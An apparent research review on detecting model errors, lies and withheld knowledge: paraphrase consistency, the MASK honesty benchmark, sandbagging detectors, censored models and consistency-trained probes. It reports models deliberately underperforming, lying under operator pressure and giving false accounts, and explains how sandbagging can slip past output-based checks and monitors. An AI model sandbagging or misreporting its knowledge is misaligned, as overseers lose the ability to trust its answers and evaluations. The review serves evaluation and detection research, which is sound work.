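1. The model writes ten rephrasings of the question, then checks each against the original and drops any that differ in meaning.
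2. The model answers each rephrasing.
3. The model compares each new question and answer, taken together, with the original pair. It needs the questions as well as the answers because "no" to "Is 3691 composite?" agrees with "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?".
4. The share of pairs that disagree with the original becomes the score. A high score suggests that the original answer was false. A second model can also answer the questions, and its disagreements then add to the score.

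On 500 questions about prime numbers, repeating the question gave an AUROC of 0.659 and rephrasing it gave 0.994. On 500 questions about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, the figures were 0.561 and 0.997.

These near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the right answer never varied within either set of questions. Every number in the first set was prime, so a model that said "yes" to every reworded question would earn a perfect AUROC without being able to recognise a prime. In the second set, the right answer was always "no". Results on open questions are a better guide. Rephrasing those raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on one benchmark and from 0.705 to 0.772 on another. A second model raised the AUROC on the first benchmark to as much as 0.880 but added almost nothing on the other.

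In the prime-number example, the warning was correct because the original answer was false. The model could produce the right answer under other wordings, which is consistent with unstable recall but also with a habit of saying "yes".

### Errors that survive every wording

Detectors of this kind rely on wrong answers varying. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address errors learned from false training data or lies told in pursuit of a reward. The first limitation matters on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 there, while probes reached between 0.77 and 0.92. *HACK* (2025) finds that confident errors persist across temperatures and are more common at 0.5 than at 1.

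A model can also refuse consistently across paraphrases. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, just as it states facts it is sure of. A model that sandbagged by declining to answer would show similarly low entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from activations. This avoids repeated sampling, but even a perfect probe would miss the confident errors that semantic entropy misses.

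*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions while varying the prompt format, for example by shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, accuracy barely changed, yet models gave different answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, four of the older models answered mostly wrong but changed only 18% to 23% of their answers. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors mainly detect consistency rather than correctness. They don't try to determine whether an inconsistent model knows the answer, because its users face much the same harm either way.

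In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort a model's errors by asking it each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. They label every question that the model got wrong in its original wording.

- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of these variations corrects.
- A confabulation is an error that none of them corrects, with the model never expressing doubt.
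- Expressed uncertainty covers questions that the model never gets right but for which it admits doubt at least once.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that vary, while Kim and colleagues use it for consistent errors, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the labels depended heavily on whether the instructions allowed doubt. When every instruction demanded an answer, 36% of errors were labelled confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" changed these figures to 4% and 32%. Many of the apparently firm errors were therefore probably guesses forced by the instructions, though a single admission of doubt is enough to change a label. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half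 of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions.

Kim and colleagues treat one correct answer as proof that the knowledge is accessible, so they can misclassify lucky guesses as semantic illusions. In the typical case they classed as a semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of paraphrases and Llama under 13%. Their scheme also has no category for suppression. A model that withheld a fact under every wording would be classed as confabulating, and one that revealed it once would be classed as having a semantic illusion.

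### What each explanation predicts

Each of the four explanations for conflicting answers predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Wrong answers across wordings | Repeating one wording | Confidence | Removing pressure to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Scatter over plausible answers, or settle on a default guess | Replies vary, unless there is a default guess | Usually low | No more right answers, perhaps more "I don't know" |
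| Unstable recall | Depend on the wording, with the right answer under some wordings | Replies mostly agree within a wording | Sometimes high even when wrong | Little change |
| Suppression | Lean toward what the pressure favours, or toward refusals | Replies often agree | Often high | The right answer returns |
| Change of meaning | Each answer is right for its own question | Replies agree | High | No change |

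Rereading the questions is the best way to detect a change of meaning. The other three explanations are harder to separate, because the first three columns describe tendencies with important exceptions. A misconception learned in training confidently and repeatedly produces the same false answer under every wording, much as suppression does. A model playing a careless pupil might vary its mistakes to make them convincing, which would look like ignorance.

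The last column is the most informative, but researchers can use it only if they can identify the pressure and remove it. They can delete an operator's instruction, but pressure from training or from the model's own aims may remain even when the prompt looks neutral.

### Asking with and without pressure

Researchers can separate the effects of wording and pressure by asking a model each paraphrase of a question several times with a reason to misreport and several times without one. This is called a crossed design.

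In this invented example, researchers choose four wordings of the question of when astronomers discovered Neptune and collect 20 replies to each wording in three conditions. In the neutral condition, the model gets only the question. In the pressure condition, the model is told in its instructions that it works for a Galileo museum whose director wants visitors to be given the date 1612. The third condition mentions the museum and Galileo's 1612 drawing but gives the model no reason to misreport the date.

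This extra condition is needed because merely mentioning a candidate can change the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, lowered models' accuracy by placing true statements about a wrong candidate in the prompt. The table shows how many replies out of 20 gave 1846.

| Condition | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19 | 18 | 19 | 8 | 64 of 80 (80%) |
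| 1612 mentioned | 18 | 17 | 18 | 7 | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Pressure to say 1612 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The neutral row isolates the effect of wording because nothing in it pushes the model to misreport. The model is right 93% of the time under the first three wordings and 40% of the time under wording 4, so the drop under wording 4 is a case of unstable recall.

Comparing rows isolates the effect of pressure. Mentioning 1612 produces a drop of 5 percentage points, and adding the director's wish produces a further drop of 50, so most of the fall is due to the motive.

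The effect of pressure also depends on the wording. Compared with the condition that only mentions 1612, pressure removes 83% of the right answers under wording 1 and 88% under wording 2, but only 28% under wording 3. Someone who saw only the bottom row would see that three wordings nearly always led to the wrong answer and one usually led to the right one. They might reasonably conclude that recall was unstable, or take the majority answer and conclude that the model believed 1612.

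The wrong answers need checking too. If they are 1612, the model is giving the director what he wants. If they are scattered over other years, the long instructions may simply have confused it. Researchers should also make sure the pressure doesn't change the question. If the instructions said the museum counts Galileo's sighting as the discovery, 1612 would be an honest answer.

An ignorant model could produce much the same bottom row, since it has no answer of its own that conflicts with the director's wish. But its neutral row would have few right answers and little agreement. We therefore need the neutral row to establish that the model had knowledge to suppress.

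### Establishing a belief before looking for a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* makes a simpler version of this comparison in 1,500 cases. Each case contains a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a false value. The prompts don't tell the model to lie, and they don't offer new evidence, because that might change its belief. The test has three steps.

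1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times, without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions about related details.
3. Another language model extracts the value from each reply, and a program compares them.

If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model is lying if it contradicts that belief under pressure, and inaccurate if the belief itself is false. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief and can't be lying about it. Zhang and colleagues instead treat inconsistency as a warning that an answer is false.

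The two indirect questions make it harder to mistake guessing for belief. A model that answered by coin flip would give consistent answers to three questions 25% of the time, but to all five only 6% of the time.

The table shows percentages for five of the models, none newer than February 2025. The "neither" column, calculated by subtraction, combines evasive replies with cases where the model had no belief.

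| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lied at least once in ten runs | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Llama 3.2 1B lied less often than any other model tested, but it was also honest the least often, because in most cases it evaded the question or had no belief to contradict. This complicates comparisons between small and large models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.6. Excluding cases without a belief weakened the correlation, but it remained negative.

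The ten-run column gives results from repeating the same pressure prompt ten times. For GPT-4o, the share of cases with a lie rises from 44.5% in one run to 63.0% in ten, so a single run misses many cases in which a model sometimes lies.

Two checks support the benchmark's labels. The labels matched hand-assigned ones 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. The second check used a follow-up message to release GPT-4o from its role and ask whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. We would expect this if the model had been suppressing what it knew and the pressure was then removed.

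The benchmark doesn't reword the pressure prompts, so it can't reveal a wording that partly defeats the pressure, as wording 3 did in the museum example. The way it handles inconsistent beliefs can also hide suppression. If the three neutral questions had been wordings 1, 2 and 4, all three replies would have been 1846 only about 34% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4). In most other cases, the model would have counted as having no belief, even though pressure was strongly affecting its answers. The method also relies on the neutral answers, and checking them involves the circularity that Cooney and colleagues concede.

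### Testing related questions

A model might give the same memorised answer to every rewording of a question without connecting it to anything else it has learned. Asking related questions tests for such connections, but it also gives the model more chances to make ordinary mistakes.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* gives a rough idea of how common these mistakes are by testing 18 models on 493 sets of logically connected questions, such as a conditional statement and its contrapositive. The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets, which contain 3.9 questions on average. If errors were independent, a model with 83% accuracy would answer every question correctly in about 49% of sets of that size. Ordinary reasoning errors are therefore enough to explain contradictions at roughly this rate.

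Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) doubt that answers to neutral prompts are always honest, so in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* they use related questions. Their Contact Searching Questions are puzzles about invented people. The model gets facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and a rule that contact passes along a chain, then must say whether the first person can reach the last. Some chains are complete, and others are missing one link. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so failure to recall a fact can't explain a wrong answer.

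They also ask each question in reverse, as in "Is it true that Lucy cannot contact Alice?". This separates a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for a particular conclusion. Let *a* and *b* be the model's accuracy on complete and broken chains, and *a*′ and *b*′ its accuracy on the reversed versions. Wu and colleagues calculate

*ρ* = ½ ln[(*a*/*b*) × (*a*′/*b*′)].

A model that says "yes" too readily might get 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones right, then 60% and 90% when the questions are reversed. The two ratios cancel, so *ρ* is 0. If a model scores 90% and 60% both times, *ρ* is 0.41, which means it tends to find a connection whether "yes" or "no" expresses it. A negative *ρ* means the model tends to miss connections. The prime-number test lacked this control.

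After asking about a long broken chain, Wu and colleagues ask about a stretch half as long that contains the same gap. They treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief. A further score, *δ*, measures how often the model gets the long question wrong and the shorter one right. With ten people in the chain, this happened on 72% of direct questions for GPT-4.1-mini, 45% for GPT-4o and none for o4-mini.

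Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough by itself, because a high *ρ* could reflect a consistent mistake and a high *δ* could mean that the longer puzzle was too difficult. They regard high values of both as strong evidence of deception, and the two scores rose together across the 16 models. But a model that loses track of long chains and then assumes they are connected would also score highly on both without hiding anything, because it would make errors in one direction on long chains and still solve short ones.

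Two of their results fit this simpler explanation. First, when they added a message saying that the user strongly suspected a connection, *ρ* moved in the direction of finding one but *δ* hardly changed. If *δ* measured how much the model concealed known facts, pressure to misreport should probably have raised it, although the message might also have influenced the short answers. Second, they asked a Qwen3 model direct questions about broken chains of 40 people. When it got the long question wrong and the short one right, its written reasoning on the long question was less than a quarter of its usual length, so it may simply have taken a shortcut.

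Xu and colleagues instead test the facts surrounding an answer. For each of 2,000 facts, they collect about eight neighbours, such as background facts about the person in the answer or things that follow from it. They ask the model each question repeatedly and calculate

score = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p*₀ is the share of right answers to the main question and the other terms are the shares for its *m* neighbours. If a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 0.75.

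This score can distinguish between answers that look equally secure. Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then compared the top and bottom 35% of such questions by neighbourhood score in a milder test with a single piece of interference. Accuracy fell by 17.6% for the high-scoring questions and 28.8% for the low-scoring ones. Three other models showed a similar gap.

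Neighbouring questions introduce errors that rewording avoids. A model can know when astronomers discovered Neptune without knowing who directed the observatory. If it always gets one neighbouring question wrong, the whole score falls to zero. The calculation also needs an answer key for every neighbouring question.

The interference results are also hard to interpret. Several agents who agree on a different answer put pressure on a model, but they also give it some evidence, so it might reasonably change its mind. *The MASK Benchmark* avoids such prompts for that reason. When Xu and colleagues asked the Qwen3 model to reconsider its reply, the fall on low-scoring questions shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%. The model could evidently still produce some of the right answers, but the result doesn't show whether it believed the wrong ones when it gave them.

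## Testing for knowledge a model withholds

Testers can compare a model's answers with and without pressure only if they know what the pressure is. People who test a model they did not build often don't know, so they have to look for signs of suppression in the answers. Those signs depend on the kind of suppression. A model that feigns ignorance, for example to look harmless on a test of dangerous abilities, can give any of many wrong answers. A model whose developer has trained it to give a false account of an event will tend to repeat that account.

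### Inconsistency as a sign of pretence

In *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues propose a test for feigned ignorance called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³. It puts several paraphrases of a question to a model and measures how much the answers differ. The premise is that a model without an ability fails in the same way each time, whereas a capable model pretending to be weak has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices don't match.

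The version they tested compares answers by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists *a* and *b* is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. C³ averages these distances, and a high average suggests sandbagging.

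This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. If three paraphrases produce answers with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine distances between the pairs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.04, and the average is 0.21. Three identical answers would score 0.

C³ doesn't need an answer key, training examples of sandbagging or access to the model's activations. Lin and colleagues tested it on models instructed to sandbag and on models trained to do so. They report that it kept some ability to detect sandbagging where other methods based only on outputs failed.

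Embedding distance is a crude measure of disagreement. "Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846" and "Astronomers discovered Neptune in 1612" differ only in the date, so their embeddings may be close, while two correct explanations that include different details may be further apart. Lin and colleagues designed C³ to work with other measures too, so a user could replace the embeddings with a comparison of meaning like the one in semantic entropy. Either version would still miss a model that answers "I don't know" to every paraphrase.

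### Honest mistakes also vary

Models that have no reason to hide anything often change their answers when a question is reworded, which fits poorly with the premise that real confusion is stable. Random sampling explains only part of the change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models about 400 questions in seven wordings each and collected five replies to every wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two replies to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two replies to the same wording. For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, 6.6% of reply pairs differed in correctness when the wording was the same, compared with 17.2% when it was different.

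The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it was right about 1% of the time. Nearly all its replies counted as wrong, so correctness could hardly vary even if the replies did. C³ compares the replies, so it would detect that variation.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) bears more directly on the premise because it examines whether unstable answers tend to be wrong. It introduces a method called C3, for Cross-Contextual Consistency, which is different from the C3 that Lin and colleagues propose. The method leaves the question unchanged and puts a neutral sentence in front of it, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about a singer's 2019 EP. It collects 30 replies with such sentences and 30 without, then measures how much the distribution of answers changes.

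Across 16 ordinary models, larger shifts went with more errors. On SimpleQA, the size of the shift separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.823. Wu, Jiang and Aragam included consistency across paraphrases for comparison, and it scored 0.773 on SimpleQA and between 0.547 and 0.841 on the other five benchmarks. Asking the same question repeatedly did slightly better than paraphrasing on all six. Honest errors in these models were therefore less stable than correct answers, so a test that treats instability as a sign of pretence risks flagging models that don't know the answer.

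C³ can still work if feigned mistakes vary even more than honest ones. But the average distance between answers over a whole test also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. Suppose this distance averages 0.05 when the model gives the right answer, 0.20 when it makes an honest mistake and 0.35 when it feigns one.

| Model | Right answers | Honest mistakes | Feigned mistakes | Average distance |
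|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and honest | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.065 |
| Weak and honest | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.155 |
| Strong and sandbagging | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.170 |

The weak model and the sandbagging model get almost the same score. Their scores on wrong answers alone differ clearly, at 0.20 against 0.35, but finding the wrong answers requires an answer key, and C³ is supposed to work without one.

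Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may not avoid the problem, because consistency can change between versions for reasons other than sandbagging. When Faghih and colleagues switched on written reasoning in Qwen 3 models, average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 3.0 points, but the share of questions the models answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. Someone who saw only the loss of consistency might suspect the models had begun to sandbag.

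### Consistent ways of pretending

Pretence can also be more regular than the premise implies. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), three small models were told to underperform on 2,000 ten-option multiple-choice questions. Only Llama 3 8B clearly complied, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%.

It did this largely by favouring certain positions in the list. When answering honestly, it chose the ten letters almost equally often, but under the instruction it chose E 51% of the time. Cacioli then rotated the options so that every letter stood for a different answer, and the model still chose E 50% of the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the rotation put the right answer at E and 4.3% when it put the right answer at A.

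The choices on individual questions were much less regular. The model gave the same letter before and after rotation on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a position-based strategy. Position can't have been the only influence, because a model that ignored the content of the options would have had an accuracy of about 10%. Counting letters over the whole test would therefore show an almost perfectly stable pattern of pretence that comparing answers question by question would miss. The letter count is a promising signal for this one model and instruction, but nobody knows how often honest models under other kinds of pressure would produce the same pattern.

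Clinical psychologists also catch people who feign memory loss by looking for scores below chance. On a test with two options per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half right. A score of 20% over many questions suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. Cacioli looked for this pattern in a pilot study with the same three models and found no score significantly below chance in 12 comparisons. Such a score would be strong evidence of withheld knowledge, but a model can sandbag without scoring below chance.

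*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes an exercise in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Tests based on outputs alone failed to detect models that imitated weaker ones.

### How many flags would be correct

A detector's reported accuracy depends on its test examples. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a companion study by Lin and colleagues, examines a classifier trained on the embeddings of honest and deceptive answers. The classifier caught 89% of deceptive answers when the test mixed answers from different models, but 2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 8%) when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

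The classifier had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer rather than whether the answer was deceptive. If one model writes all the lies and another writes all the honest answers, a classifier can succeed by learning how each one phrases its answers. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving the classifier honest answers from two models, and it could also tell those apart.

They found a related fault in trusted monitoring, in which a second model reads the answers and rates how suspicious they are. Its ratings correlated at −0.66 with correctness, so it tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious whether or not the monitored model was hiding anything. They advise testing detectors on honest and deceptive answers from the same model, controlling for correctness, and checking what happens when every answer is honest.

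In this study, C³ caught 67% of sandbagging cases (its recall) and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones (its false positive rate). The chance that a flagged case really is sandbagging depends on both rates and on how common sandbagging is. The table applies these rates to an imagined group of 1,000 models.

| Share that sandbag | Sandbagging models flagged | Honest models flagged | Flags that are correct |
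|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 12% |
| 10% | 67 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 60% |
| 50% | 335 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 93% |

If 1% of models sandbag and the test has 67% recall and a 5% false positive rate, about seven of every eight flags are false alarms. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for half the flags to be correct. A flag is still informative, because it multiplies the odds of sandbagging by about 13 (0.67/0.05). A clean result is weaker evidence. If 10% of models sandbag, 3.7% of those that pass the test are still sandbagging.

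Repeating the test with new questions would help if its errors were independent from one run to the next. But if a model's honest answers are naturally erratic, the test would probably flag it every time, so further flags would add little evidence. Developers would need another kind of evidence, such as a test that changes the model's reason to sandbag.

### Exam questions and casual questions

A model that sandbags only during tests should do better on questions that don't look like a test. One experiment applied this idea to 200 questions related to biosecurity, each written in a formal version styled as an exam question and a casual version styled as an ordinary user's message, with loose spelling and punctuation. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered both versions, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to answer wrongly if a question looked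 like part of a laboratory's test.

Under that instruction, all three models scored at least 50 points higher on the casual questions than on the formal ones. Without it, accuracy was nearly the same on both, so the difference in style had little effect by itself. The experimenter then kept the instruction and the casual questions but added a statement that each question was part of an evaluation. Accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the models had been treating the casual questions as real requests.

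The casual questions ask for the same facts as the formal ones, but they change the apparent purpose of the exchange, which determines whether the instruction applies. They are therefore not paraphrases in the sense required for an invariance test. In terms of the Galileo museum example, switching from a formal question to a casual one moves from the pressure condition toward the neutral one. The resulting gap measures the effect of pressure, so it is better evidence of suppression than ordinary inconsistency across rewordings.

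The evidence would be weaker for a model with unknown aims, because the tester would have no instruction to remove for comparison. The tester would have to compare the model's gap with those of other models, some of which might also sandbag. The experiment left refusals out of its accuracy figures, so if a model refuses different questions in the two versions, its two scores cover different questions. A model that recognised the casual questions as a test could also sandbag on both versions and show no gap.

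### Models trained to give false accounts

A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly may behave differently from one that gives false answers because of its ordinary training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied the second kind in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). Several Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models may refuse to answer, change the subject or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly.

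Casademunt and colleagues built their test in four steps.

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest factual accuracy, using 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answered each test question 20 times. Facts that appeared in at least three replies and passed a check by another model became the reference, more than 1,500 in all.
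4. A further model judged whether each reply from a censored model stated, contradicted or omitted each fact.

The selection makes the censored models look worse than they would on typical questions about these topics. It also favours questions that drew false answers over questions that drew refusals, because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a false answer scored close to 0. Some questions may have scored badly because Qwen3-32B didn't know the answer.

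A single reply from Qwen3-32B included 45% of the reference facts on average, and 37% of its replies contradicted at least one. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images, included 14% of the facts on average, and 45% of its replies contradicted at least one. It also refused more often, in 18% of replies compared with 6% for Qwen3-32B.

The researchers then pooled ten replies to each question. They counted a fact as stated if more replies affirmed it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if more replies contradicted it than affirmed it. The table gives the percentages of facts stated and contradicted for the unmodified models and for four ways of trying to draw out the truth. The remaining facts never came up.

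| Method | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Sixteen truthful examples | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Plain-text continuation | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Honesty training | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |

Telling the models to be truthful did little. First showing them 16 questions on unrelated subjects, with truthful answers, worked much better for the larger model. In the plain-text method, the model continues a document instead of replying as a chatbot. The document contrasts a censored Chinese AI with an unbiased one, and the model fills in what the unbiased one would say. Honesty training is further training on examples of general honesty, such as admitting to an earlier deception.

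None of this material covered the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the models themselves. In the smaller model, honesty training raised the share of facts stated from 26.5% to 73.2%. Before that training, the model evidently held many facts that it seldom stated or usually contradicted.

It is less clear whether the methods worked by making the models more inclined to be honest. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations, even ones that had nothing to do with truthfulness, improved the answers, as did training on ordinary chat data. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods succeed by impairing a model's ability to hide information. A test of suppression works under either explanation, because in both cases the right answer returns when whatever suppressed it weakens.

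Another possible explanation is that the models weren't withholding anything. They were probably trained on both official Chinese accounts and foreign ones, and may have learned each as something a certain kind of speaker says. Asking for the words of an "unbiased AI" would then elicit the foreign account without showing that the model believed it. The plain-text results alone can't rule this out. The 16 examples and the honesty training are stronger evidence against it because neither mentioned censorship or asked the model to speak for anyone else, but they may still have moved the model toward a different style of source.

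### Asking the model to judge its own answers

Lie detection is another way to check whether the models believed the official account. Casademunt and colleagues showed each censored model its own earlier replies, presented as another model's, and asked whether they were accurate. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false replies a method flags and the share of truthful replies it passes, so guessing would score 50%.

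| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the reply | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| The model judges it as another model's work | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| The model is asked whether its own last reply was inaccurate | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| Probe on activations | 71.3 | 82.7 |

Both models could usually recognise their own false statements as false, which would be surprising if they fully accepted the official account. However, replies that defend government policy often have a recognisable tone, and a model could learn to classify replies as false by their tone without knowing which facts are wrong. The researchers also left out replies for which their measures of honesty disagreed, so the remaining replies were probably easier to classify than a full sample would be.

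The direct question failed badly with the smaller model, producing admissions of inaccuracy after 52% of its truthful replies and only 21% of its false ones. The probe, trained on short statements unrelated to the censored topics, did about as well as self-judgment on the smaller model but flagged 43% of the larger model's truthful replies.

Some of the same methods also worked on larger models. For DeepSeek-R1, 16 truthful examples raised the share of facts stated across ten replies from 26.1% to 92.0% and cut the share contradicted from 24.8% to 3.6%. For Qwen3.5-397B, the plain-text method worked better than the examples, raising the share stated from 39.5% to 80.5% and cutting the share contradicted from 32.2% to 7.2%.

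No method removed every falsehood. Even the best result for Qwen3-VL-8B left a fifth of the facts contradicted more often than affirmed. Sixteen truthful examples raised the share of the facts that each of its replies contained from 14% to 34%, but about as many replies had at least one contradiction (48% against 45%).

### Choosing the true answer from a mixed set

Casademunt and colleagues could recognise the true statements because they had a reference to check them against. In a real investigation, a tester may have nine conflicting replies and no independent way to tell which is right.

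Majority vote, the obvious method, fails when a model usually suppresses what it knows. In the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B, the majority across ten replies contradicted 43.8% of the facts and affirmed 26.5%, so the vote was wrong on about 62% of the facts that had a majority either way. For Qwen3-32B, which lied less often, the figure was about 24%.

Collecting more replies makes a majority vote less accurate when the model usually gives the same false answer. Suppose each reply is independent and has a 0.3 probability of being true, and the model otherwise repeats one falsehood. A majority of three replies is then right 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10%. The truth appears at least once in 96% of sets of nine, but it is usually outvoted.

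A tester with a limited number of questions is more likely to find a rarely stated answer by rewording a question than by repeating it. When Faghih and colleagues used five wordings once each instead of one wording five times, the chance of at least one right answer rose by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. Nothing in particular would have made their models suppress answers, so the gain could be larger or smaller in a censored model. In either case, the tester still has to recognise the right answer.

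Always choosing the minority answer would be no better as a general rule, because in an honest model the minority answers are mostly mistakes. But if a tester knows which answer the model is under pressure to give, an answer that goes against that pressure deserves extra weight, much as a court gives weight to an admission that harms the person making it.

The museum example can be used to work out how much weight. The director wants visitors to hear 1612, and nine replies to paraphrases contain 1612 six times and 1846 three times. Assume that a model that holds 1846 would give it in 30% of replies under this pressure, and that a model that really holds 1612 would stray to 1846 in 5%. With independent replies, the observed set is

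(0.30/0.05)³ × (0.70/0.95)⁶ ≈ 35

times as likely if the model holds 1846. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the minority answer is almost certainly what the model holds.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 5% figure. If a model that held 1612 would give 1846 in 20% of replies, perhaps because 1846 is often mentioned alongside Neptune, the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the replies provide almost no evidence either way. Replies to similar paraphrases are also not fully independent, so nine of them may carry no more information than three or four independent replies. A tester could estimate how often the model strays from an answer it holds by using questions on which the favoured answer is known to be true, provided the model treats those questions in the same way.

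The study's other methods also help a tester choose between candidate answers. The tester can ask the model to judge each answer as if someone else had written it, or see which answer becomes more common after honesty training. But without a reference, a tester would not have known that self-judgment worked on Qwen3-VL-8B while direct questions gave misleading results. The tester therefore needs to try each method on the same model, using questions that are subject to the same pressure and whose answers can be verified elsewhere.

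## Training a probe to ignore wording

When a model gives conflicting replies, a probe on its activations might show which answer the model represents as true. Training a probe normally requires statements that people have labelled true or false, so it is limited to questions that people can answer. The probe may learn what people believe instead of what is true, or it may learn the phrasing of its training examples. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction that indicated honesty almost perfectly on the original questions had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones.

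Logical consistency can partly replace labels when training a probe. If a model's activations encode whether a statement is true, a probe that reads this information should give opposite results for a statement and its negation, and the same result for every paraphrase. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe using negations, and a later method, VINC-S, adds paraphrases.

### Contrast-consistent search

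*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on yes-or-no questions without using the correct answers.

1. Answer each question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but nothing in the training data indicates which.
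2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Normalise the activations. From each "yes" text, subtract the average over all the "yes" texts, and from each "no" text, the average over all the "no" texts.
4. Train a probe that converts the normalised activations *x* into a probability that the text is true, 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*·*x* + *b*)). Training adjusts the weights *θ* and the constant *b* to minimise a penalty called the loss.

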